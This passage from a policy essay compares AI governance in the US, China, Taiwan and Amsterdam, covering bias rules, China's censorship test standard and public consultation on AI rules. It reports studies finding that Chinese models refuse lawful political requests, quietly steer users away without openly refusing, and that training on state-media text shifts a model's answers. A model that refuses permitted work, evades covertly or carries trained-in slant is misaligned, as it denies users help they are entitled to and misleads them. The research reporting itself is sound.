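OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* made some of these ideas binding on agencies in March 2024. An agency using AI that affected people's rights had to assess the system's effects on equity, reduce any discrimination it found, and consult the people affected. Otherwise, it had to stop using the system. In April 2024, five cabinet departments joined a pledge by four other agencies to enforce existing civil rights and consumer laws when automated systems are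 used.

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That month the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had signed the pledge, removed its guidance on AI and disparate impact from its website. In April OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the 2024 rules after barely a year. In another executive order that month, Trump told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in federally funded programmes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so workers can still sue over it, but federal agencies are much less likely to help them.

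The Biden administration reasoned that software can reproduce discrimination without anyone intending it, and that a government using such software has a duty to protect the people it affects. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* describes this as an emphasis on accountability, particularly for the government's own systems. Trump's officials thought the rules were slowing agencies down. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in adopting AI (White House, 2025). The Trump administration also objected to disparate impact liability because it believed such liability pushes companies to decide by race, an argument it later made in Colorado.

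The Biden and Trump administrations both believed that AI can absorb bias and that the government shouldn't pay for it. Biden's officials looked for bias in unequal results between groups, while Trump's look for it in deliberate attempts to correct those results. A new administration can keep procedures while changing the value they serve, and some of the Biden-era procedures remain. The 2025 rules still single out AI that can seriously affect civil rights or access to services, and the Department of Energy requires an assessment of civil rights implications before a purchase. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article on both sets of rules, calls such memoranda "intermediate instruments" because they convert broad principles into structures and procedures.

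Such rules can change quickly because they don't need a vote in Congress. A developer that redesigned its model for the 2024 rules had about a year before they were replaced, and the neutrality memorandum is due to expire in December 2027.

### The order against state AI laws

Contract terms affect only companies that want federal business, and states can regulate the rest. On the day OMB issued its neutrality memorandum, Trump signed an order against state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He also asked for a proposal to Congress for a national standard that would override state laws, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

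The administration's main argument was the cost of complying with differing state laws. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 AI bills and that the industry would face "50 states running in 50 different directions". GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* notes that the order stressed the burden on start-ups. A company with five employees can't easily follow 50 definitions of a high-risk system. States could reply that Congress had passed no general AI law, so overriding state laws without a replacement would leave people unprotected.

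An executive order can't cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The administration has asked to join the lawsuit over Colorado's Act, but Colorado's replacement law and California's rules are still due to take effect in January 2027.

Developers that sell to both federal and state governments may have to satisfy each one's idea of bias. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, warned that under the clause's first draft, federal buyers might treat the demographic bias tests that states increasingly require as prohibited ideological content. GSA has since dropped the prohibition but kept its right to test for such content. The Energy Department's clause requires demographic bias tests.

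## China's rules for generative AI: official values as a pass rate

China's rules cover any company that offers generative AI to the mainland public. They require at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks, including content that violates the state's official values. American neutrality clauses, by contrast, bind only companies that want federal contracts, and no agency has published how neutral a model must be.

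### Twelve values and 31 risks

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", a list of twelve that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony are goals for the nation. Freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law are goals for society, and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship are goals for individuals.

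A company can't easily prove that its chatbot upholds a value such as friendship, so Article 4 lists forbidden content, such as anything that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity, promotes terrorism or spreads false and harmful information. An earlier draft, also called *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, would have required whatever a model generated to "reflect" the official values. Dropping that wording made the duty much easier to test, because an inspector can look for incitement but could hardly decide whether an ordinary answer, such as a recipe, reflects patriotism.

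Much of Article 4 is nonpolitical. Providers must prevent discrimination based on ethnicity, faith, sex, age, health and other characteristics, and must respect people's privacy, reputation and intellectual property. Other articles require consent to use personal information in training and forbid providers to collect more of it than they need.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a technical standard that lists 31 risks. It has been in force since 1 November 2025.

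| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harming the national image, separatism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Privacy, reputation, physical or mental health | 20 |
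| Failing services with special safety needs | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, made a similar distinction in introducing its translation of a 2024 forerunner. It noted that many of the risks, such as algorithmic bias, are widely recognised internationally, while the guidelines on the country's political system and history are specific to China's censored internet.

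Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies also help write the EU's AI standards, but the European committee's draft lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

Converting the official values into risks leaves some of them out. The list of risks has an entry for harming the national image but none for democracy or freedom, so a model that never helped anyone exercise either could still get a perfect score for safe content.

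### How a model passes

The standard's assessment method starts with three banks of questions. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the other 870. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 for each of the 17 risks concerning official values and discrimination.

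The third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer. They cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, culture and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Without this bank, a company could easily pass with a model that refused everything, which would do very well on content because a refusal contains no subversion or obscenity.

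Testers then draw random samples from the banks. People grade the answers to at least 1,000 questions, and software grades the answers to at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must pass in each case. Testers also draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The table shows two versions of an invented chatbot.

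| Test | Sample | Target | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content, graded by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 932 | 921 |
| Safe content, graded by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 915 | 908 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 288 | 283 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 18 | 13 |
| **Result** | | | **Fail** | **Fail** |

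The first version refuses three more harmless questions than the limit allows. The company retrains it to refuse less often, and the second version meets that limit but answers 17 questions it should have refused, two more than allowed. The company has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart, because making it more or less cautious about every question fixes one failure but causes the other.

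The main text of the standard requires the 90% rate. The refusal limits and sample sizes come from an appendix of reference methods. On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal or "unhealthy" content, and answer all others.

A single pass rate can hide a serious fault. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern gender discrimination, a sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that gave sexist answers to all of them would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably.

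The test also covers only the model's raw output. Companies are expected to keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, updated weekly, and can use it to block answers the model would otherwise have given. Before training, they must reject any data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or unhealthy.

### Filing before release

The interim measures require providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. That phrase is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. Research and in-house tools are exempt as long as the public can't use them.

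The company tests its own model, and regulators and outside evaluators can check it against the same standard. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, explains that the provincial cyberspace office sends a filing to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC publishes a filing number for each service that passes. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app.

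The measures call this a filing, but *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes it as government approval before release. The paper cites a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams that audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counted 48 more in January and February 2026 (*Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026) and another 72 in March and April.

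Penalties for breaking the measures range from a warning to suspension of the service, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### What the models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and Human Rights Watch reports. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%. The foreign models refused at most 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate in about 22% of cases, compared with 6% to 10% for the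 foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

Most of those models date from 2023, and a high refusal rate could simply mean that a model is cautious. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by giving newer models the same requests in different settings. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in Chinese cities.

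The four American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad. Organising a petition in China can be dangerous for the user, which may explain their caution and some of the Chinese models' gap. That gap fell from 62 percentage points to about 20 when Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models in Chinese instead of English. But the models avoided helping without openly refusing, for instance by directing the user to official channels, in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones.

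The Chinese models were most likely to refuse requests to help people organise. They refused 54% of requests to mobilise others in support of the government, but only 24% of requests to express a supportive opinion. They also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. A model can refuse such requests and still meet the standard's 5% limit on refusing harmless questions, because companies write those questions and can leave out petitions and criticism. Liu and colleagues argue that developers will make their models refuse too much when a forbidden answer is riskier for them than a needless refusal.

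Smaller tests mostly had similar results. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) paired 32 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen with Western parallels such as the Kent State shootings. For 29 pairs, at least one Chinese model censored only the question about China, though this standard is easy to meet when many models are tested. All six Chinese models failed the ten-question test in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), but the questions concern Taiwan's sovereignty, so the test partly measures whether a model takes the other side of a political dispute. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factually grounded claims critical of China and found that ten of 19 models from various countries treated them much like other political claims. It attributed part of the low compliance of two Chinese labs' models to censorship.

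### Regulation or training data

Chinese models could also differ because they are trained on text shaped by censors and state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), showed that such text influences foreign models too. They found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in a large open training dataset matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. When they trained the American model Llama 2 further on as few as 6,400 such documents, it gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original. Human raters also judged commercial models' answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons.

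Training data explains a flattering tone better than it explains refusals. Pan and Xu reasoned that if Chinese text were the main cause, a model's refusals should depend heavily on the language of the question. Language made some difference, but much less than whether the model was Chinese. The gap in refusals between Chinese and foreign models also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against explaining it by general differences in technology or customers' tastes. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the measures took effect, but its academic origins may also explain its openness.

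*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen before and after post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model responds after it has learned from text. The two versions' internal activity diverged sharply on China-sensitive questions, while a similar pair of Llama models showed no such divergence. This suggests that post-training introduced the sensitivity, but it can't show that anyone intended it.

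Regulation probably explains much of the restriction that researchers observe, since the law requires restriction of that kind. None of these studies proves this, and Pan and Xu say that theirs doesn't establish cause, as do Liu and colleagues. The two explanations also overlap, because the standard restricts which data companies may train on.

### Rules for AI companions

China's newest rules concern chatbots that act like friends, partners or relatives. The CAC and four other bodies issued them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), they cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" and exclude customer service, office work and education. Providers must send users a reminder after more than two hours of continuous use, step in when users show signs of dependency or extreme distress,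 and give users control over their data. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that virtual partners and relatives are banned completely for children.

Officials justified the rules by citing the risk of emotional dependence. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Many parents outside China would share that worry. The rules also include content requirements and safety assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

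The two-hour reminder is precise and easy to program, but companies have to guess what the duty concerning "signs of dependency" covers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen withdrew user-created agents shortly before the rules took effect.

On 2 April, ten departments issued a separate measure on ethics review. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that it turns abstract principles into procedures that officials can check. The lawyers also describe a draft rule on digital humans.

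### A precise number for vague offences

The pass rate gives companies a clear target. Before it files, a start-up can find out how many questions it needs, how many answers to sample and how many mistakes it is allowed. Users benefit too, because the limit on needless refusals makes it harder for a company to avoid mistakes by refusing to answer. An American vendor trying to avoid "unsolicited ideological content" has no comparable figure to aim for.

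But the pass rate is only as precise as the graders' judgement of each answer. Suppose someone asks why China's birth rate has fallen, and the chatbot mentions the harsh enforcement of the one-child policy. One grader might call that history, and another might say it harms the national image. The standard requires companies to write their own criteria for recognising each risk, so they have to predict what the CAC would think. A company whose criteria are too strict loses little, as long as it keeps questions like this one out of the bank of harmless questions.

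Pan and Xu also warn that foreign companies building on Chinese models may unknowingly pass the restrictions on to their own customers, who never agreed to China's rules.

### The state's values and the people's

Officials justify the rules by saying that generative AI brings new dangers and the public needs a minimum level of safety. Few people anywhere want chatbots to spread ethnic hatred or leak their medical records. The interim measures aim to give equal weight to development and security, and *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) describes the rules for human-like services as protecting national security, the public interest and citizens' rights.

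One objection to these rules is that a state's declared values may not be its people's. Chinese citizens could comment on drafts of the rules, but the twelve values were chosen by the Communist Party, which voters can't replace. Even citizens who accept all twelve may disagree with their official meanings. For example, someone who thinks democracy includes collecting signatures against a new incinerator could reasonably feel that a chatbot upholds democracy by helping her collect them.

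The restrictions also make it harder to find out how many people agree with her. A government without competitive elections can learn what its citizens want partly through petitions and public criticism, and Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models often refuse requests for these.

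## Taiwan and Amsterdam: asking citizens before writing the rule

Taiwan's government and the city of Amsterdam both asked people for their views while working out how to deal with fraud. Taiwan invited a cross-section of the public to discuss fake content online, and the participants mostly supported what the government was already planning. Amsterdam consulted a council of benefit recipients about software that would select benefit applications to investigate, and the council opposed the plan.

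### Recruiting 447 people by text message

By early 2024, scammers were buying ads on Taiwanese social media in which deepfakes of celebrities recommended fake investments. On 23 March the Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on using AI to protect "information integrity", roughly whether people can trust what they see online. A Taiwanese university ran it with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. They used deliberative polling, in which organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

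Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs sent 200,000 text messages from 111, a short number reserved for the government, to random phone numbers. It received 1,760 valid replies, according to its *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The organisers chose participants from the people who replied to match the population by sex, age and region, and separately recruited digital industry professionals through companies and social networks. Both sessions were attended by 447 people, in 44 groups of about ten, including 12 groups for the digital industry professionals.

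Fewer than 1% of the people invited at random replied, so the participants weren't a random sample. About 88% had at least a college education. The organisers had aimed for about half to need a computer or the internet for work, but 93% did. Matching on sex, age and region couldn't correct this. Older people with little schooling may be easier targets for a fake investment ad, but few of them would have been in the discussion.

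### An afternoon of discussion

Seven experts advised on a handbook that set out arguments for and against each proposal. At the event, participants watched two short videos and talked in their groups on Stanford's platform, which works without a human moderator. The software manages the speaking order, limits speaking time and prompts quiet members to contribute. The groups also prepared questions for a panel of eight academics and other experts. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after the event, and the ministry counted a rating of 6 or more as support.

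The organisers had also chosen the topics. One was whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. The other three were how large platforms should use AI to analyse threats to information integrity, to maintain that integrity and to raise its standards. Someone who wanted platforms to use less AI would have had to reject the premise of those three topics. None of the four topics mentioned advertising or fraud.

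The ratings also let participants agree with more than one option in the first topic. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71.5% must have agreed with both. That shows broad support for action, but it gives a legislature little help in deciding who should bear primary responsibility.

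The table shows some of the other proposals. Its last column draws on Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, which describes the July 2024 anti-fraud law.

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change, in percentage points | Platforms' duties under the anti-fraud law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 | Labels only for ads showing an AI-generated likeness of a person |
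| Fine platforms heavily for harmful use of AI | 85.5% | −4.4 | Fines for failing to act against fraud |
| Suspend AI systems that break integrity standards | 83.5% | −6.9 | No such duty, but the government can restrict traffic to a platform |
| Have a citizens' group oversee fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 | No such duty |
| Make platforms disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 | No such duty, but platforms must report yearly on the ads they remove |

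Support for disclosing algorithms fell from 83.1% to 55.6% in one afternoon. Participants may have learned that disclosure could help scammers avoid detection, or one side may have had a more persuasive speaker. The ministry doesn't explain the change, and it reports no comparison group that answered both surveys without the discussion. Scores on a knowledge quiz rose by only half a question on average. Still, a legislature that relied on the first survey would have overestimated how firmly people held this view.

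### What reached the law

Audrey Tang, who was digital minister at the time, credits the assembly with a large part in how the law came about. In Tang's account, a language model combined one idea from each room into a core package, and participants voted on it. Tang says the organisers then showed legislators, whatever their ideology, that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package and nobody was very unhappy. The package's best-known measures were to treat unsigned ads as probable scams, make platforms liable for losses from deepfake ads, and slow down services that didn't comply.

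The cabinet approved a bill on 9 May (Focus Taiwan, *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content*, 2024). The legislature passed it on 12 July (Taiwan Today, *EY welcomes LY’s passage of fraud-fighting regulations*, 2024), less than four months after the assembly.

The law contains versions of all three measures. Platforms must verify who publishes and who pays for each ad. They must remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of a notice from the authorities, and platforms that don't can share liability for victims' losses. Fines range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $6,900 to $345,000), and in serious cases the government can restrict a platform's traffic or block access to it. The law covers Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok.

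It is harder to show that these measures came from the assembly. In *AI against AI*, Tang wrote that a 2023 change to securities law had already made platforms jointly liable for fraudulent ads they didn't remove within 24 hours of a report. Four days after the assembly, in *Conversation with Stanford graduate students* (2024), Tang described mandatory digital signatures for advertisers as coming soon and explained which websites the bill's definitions left out. The ministry had listed digital signatures among the topics for citizens to discuss, and Tang told the students that participants favoured them. But the ministry's published results don't include the level of support for verifying advertisers, making platforms liable or slowing their traffic.

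The assembly probably helped the government more with passing the bill than with writing it. Legislators from rival parties could support the bill knowing that a cross-section of the public had discussed similar ideas and liked them. That contribution matters, though less than choosing the rule would have. The clearest evidence of influence would be a case where participants disagreed with officials and got their way. Citizen oversight of fact-checking might have been such a case, but the law didn't make it a duty, despite 79.4% support.

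Officials also relaxed the signature proposal. Tang had argued that only a government-approved digital signature would work, because scammers can easily fake or steal a photo of an ID card. Under the final rules, a platform can instead use a one-time password or check a bank account, depending on how risky it considers the advertiser.

### Whether scam ads fell

The identity checks became mandatory in January 2025. Later that year, the ministry told Reuters (2025) that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. But internal Meta documents reviewed by Reuters show that in the company's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%.

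The two estimates cover different things. Meta tested the immediate effect of one measure, while the ministry described a year of fines, identity checks, public reporting and its own AI system for scanning ads, and counted only two kinds of ad. Both organisations also had an interest in the answer. The ministry was judging its own law, and Meta had estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

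The threat of fines seems to have mattered more to Meta than the public's wishes. Taiwan had ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers in 2023, but Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy regulators. Under the new rules, regulators threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to comply. When a reporter tried to buy scam-like ads as an experiment, Meta's system blocked him from aiming them at Taiwan or Singapore, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

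Some of the harm moved to other countries, where nobody had asked people about the rule. Many scammers target several countries at once, so when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its software showed the ad more often elsewhere. Meta acknowledged in one of its documents that this would redistribute the harm along with the revenue.

Money lost to fraud is a better measure of harm than the number of ads. According to a police dashboard cited by the Taiwan Stock Exchange, losses were NT$5.99 billion in November 2025, 57% lower than in August 2024. But those losses include many kinds of fraud, and the advertising rules were only one part of the government's response. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* (2026) attributes a similar fall of 50% to a wider campaign involving several agencies.

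Tang's claim that people in Taiwan "just don't see deepfake ads anymore" is overstated. In August 2026 the ministry fined Meta NT$5 million over the disclosure of AI-generated likenesses in ads and another NT$5 million over its handling of suspected scams, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Meta said it had dealt with more than 99% of cases on time.

Opposition legislators thought the fines were far too low, at an average of NT$31,000 per case. They put two-year fraud losses at NT$164.3 billion and said that 90% of scam ads came from Meta's platforms, according to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*. The ministry has pointed to the platforms' own removal figures, reporting in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source* that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. A count of removals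 doesn't measure how many ads got through, and it can rise because scammers are posting more.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began with a model, Smart Check, and tried to make it fair. The model was meant to help staff decide which applications for living-cost benefits to investigate. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* shows that the city carried out data protection and human rights assessments and followed an ethical guide.

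The model used 15 criteria and left out sensitive ones such as nationality and sex, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each criterion, so a caseworker can see how much an applicant's assets, for example, added to the score.

The city defined fairness as spreading the burden of needless investigations evenly across different groups. This is close to requiring equal false positive rates, which suit both benefit checks and bail hearings because the person wrongly flagged bears the harm.

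Early versions failed that test, wrongly flagging migrants and men more often than others. The city responded by reweighting the data, which means changing how much each past case counts when the model is trained.

An invented example shows how reweighting usually works. The city has files on 1,000 past investigations. Investigators found a problem in 200 of 400 migrants' files (50%) and in 180 of 600 other people's files (30%). A model trained on these files may learn to treat anything that tends to go with being a migrant as a sign of a problem. Reweighting the files brings both groups to the overall rate of 38%. Each migrant's file counts as 0.76 of a file if it has a problem and 1.24 if it doesn't, which makes the migrants' rate 152/400, or 38%. For the other group, the weights are about 1.27 for files with a problem and 0.89 for files without one.

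Reweighting corrects or distorts the data depending on why the rates differed. If caseworkers had searched migrants' files more closely, the 50% partly reflected their own suspicion, and it was right to remove that effect. If migrants made more mistakes because the forms were only in Dutch, the weights would hide a real pattern and the model would miss some errors. The files alone can't show which explanation is true. Reweighting also balances only the old files, and only for the groups someone has chosen, so it doesn't guarantee equal results for new applicants.

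### The pilot and the recipients' council

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check on real applications. The city later disclosed several versions of the model and data on how it had judged applicants, in response to a public records request from MIT Technology Review (2025), the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Their joint investigation found that the direction of the bias had changed, with Smart Check now wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. They also found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a group the city's documents hadn't mentioned.

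The model was also little better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and it led to more investigations, when the city had hoped for fewer. The Pulitzer Center, which republished the news investigation of the project, describes the system as still neither fair nor effective after the time and money the city had put into it. The city could have adjusted the weights again, but it had no strong evidence that the next version would treat new applicants as evenly as old ones. It dropped the project, and the register lists September 2023 as the end date.

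The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, had objected before the pilot. Its members feared discrimination and disliked the project's premise that software should look for signs of wrongdoing in everyone who applied for help. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought some of the project's problems could not be fixed.

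Equal error rates don't address an objection to using the system at all. A version of Smart Check that wrongly flagged exactly 10% of every group would have met the city's definition of fairness, but the council could still have thought it wrong to treat applicants as suspects. The city had asked for comments on how to build the system, and the council objected to building it. Officials listened but went ahead with the pilot, and stopped the project only because of the pilot's results.

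Not every objection should stop a project. Caseworkers were already choosing whom to investigate, and they have biases too, so dropping the model didn't end suspicion of applicants. A model that led to fewer needless investigations would have been better for honest applicants than the existing system. It was reasonable to test whether the model could do this, but the council's warning was a reason to test it for longer on past applications before using it on people who needed money for rent.

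### A sample of everyone, or the people a system will judge

Taiwan's approach would have worked poorly in Amsterdam. Suppose one adult in 20 receives benefits. A random assembly of 447 people would include about 22 recipients, or roughly one for every two groups of ten. The other 425 would pay for benefit fraud through their taxes and would never be investigated themselves. They might support Smart Check by a large majority without having to consider what it is like to prove to a city official that you are poor.

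In Taiwan nearly everyone sees online ads and could fall for a scam, so a cross-section of the public also represented the people the law would protect. Most of the burden fell on platforms and scammers, who were not among the people invited by text message, and this made 85% agreement easier to reach.

A council of recipients has weaknesses too. Its members know how an investigation feels, but people who join such a council may be more politically active or more distrustful of the city than other applicants. They also don't speak for taxpayers, who can fairly expect benefits to go to those entitled to them. A city could ask a random sample how much effort to put into preventing fraud, and ask benefit recipients which methods are tolerable. It would have to decide in advance what to do if the recipients say that no method is tolerable.

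### Turning votes into rules for a chatbot

In Taiwan and Amsterdam, officials and data scientists turned the public's views into the final rule. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried to give the public a more direct role by using public votes to write the principles used to train a language model. In *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project explains that the training method suited public input because it steers a model through written principles that anyone can read.

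About 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, sex, income and region, answered the request "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Letting people add statements partly answers the complaint that organisers frame the question, although Anthropic and its partner still wrote the first statements and moderated those that participants added.

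Polis sorts people into groups according to how they vote. It scores each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement, which favours statements that every group supports and protects a minority from rules it strongly dislikes. Suppose there are 800 people in one group and 200 in another. If 95% of the large group and 40% of the small one support a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher, even though fewer people agree with it.

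Anthropic then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two answers. For example, "The AI should give balanced information" would become "Choose the answer that gives more balanced information". About half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities.

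*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and race. It did equally well in tests of language, maths, helpfulness and harmlessness, although it had been reasonable to worry that the public's rules would make it less capable. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse. The comparison doesn't show whether participants would have recognised their wishes in the answers.

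The method also works best on questions that people agree about. Statements that divide the groups drop out, so the final list includes little on the subjects people most disagree about. The model still has to answer questions on those subjects, and its answers then depend on other training that participants didn't vote on.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult requests, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Most of the rankings agreed with the document, and the company changed some passages where they didn't. It rejected other changes that participants favoured, including letting its models write political messages tailored to particular audiences, because it worried about large-scale manipulation. That may well have been the right decision, but OpenAI had the final say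 and participants could not appeal.

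## Whose values should count

OpenAI chose whom to ask, what to ask them and which answers to act on. Someone makes these choices in every consultation, usually before it begins. The risk researcher Seth Baum (2020) sorts them into three questions in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Standing is the question of whose views or interests count, measurement is how to find out what those people value, and aggregation is how to combine their differing views into one choice.

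Baum had in mind AI systems that would learn their ethics from society, but any public body that asks for views faces the same questions. It has to answer them itself before the consultation can start. Similarly, women in the United States first gained the vote when men, who already had it, voted to give it to them.

### Who has standing

About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and almost none of them can vote. Baum thinks this may do little harm as long as their parents have a say, since parents invest heavily in their children's success. That seems right for a rule on school places, but less so for one on companion chatbots, because a parent may want the chatbot to keep the child busy.

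Foreigners usually have no say in a rule, even when it hurts them. When Taiwan tightened its rules, some scam ads moved to countries whose people had not been consulted. American policy on counting effects abroad has changed twice in recent years. In 2023 OMB, the White House budget office, revised its guidance on analysing regulations and explained when agencies could consider a rule's global effects (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*). A 2025 order on energy requires agencies to report effects abroad separately from those at home, to "prioritize the interests of the American people" (reproduced in Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2025).

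People who don't exist yet can't answer a survey, so their standing often depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst marks down a future cost for each year of delay. At 2%, the rate in the 2023 guidance, a $1 million harm 50 years from now counts as about $372,000 today. At 7%, the higher of the two rates in the 2003 version, it counts as about $34,000. There are decent reasons to discount, such as the growth of money invested now, but whoever picks the rate also decides how much weight to give harms to future generations.

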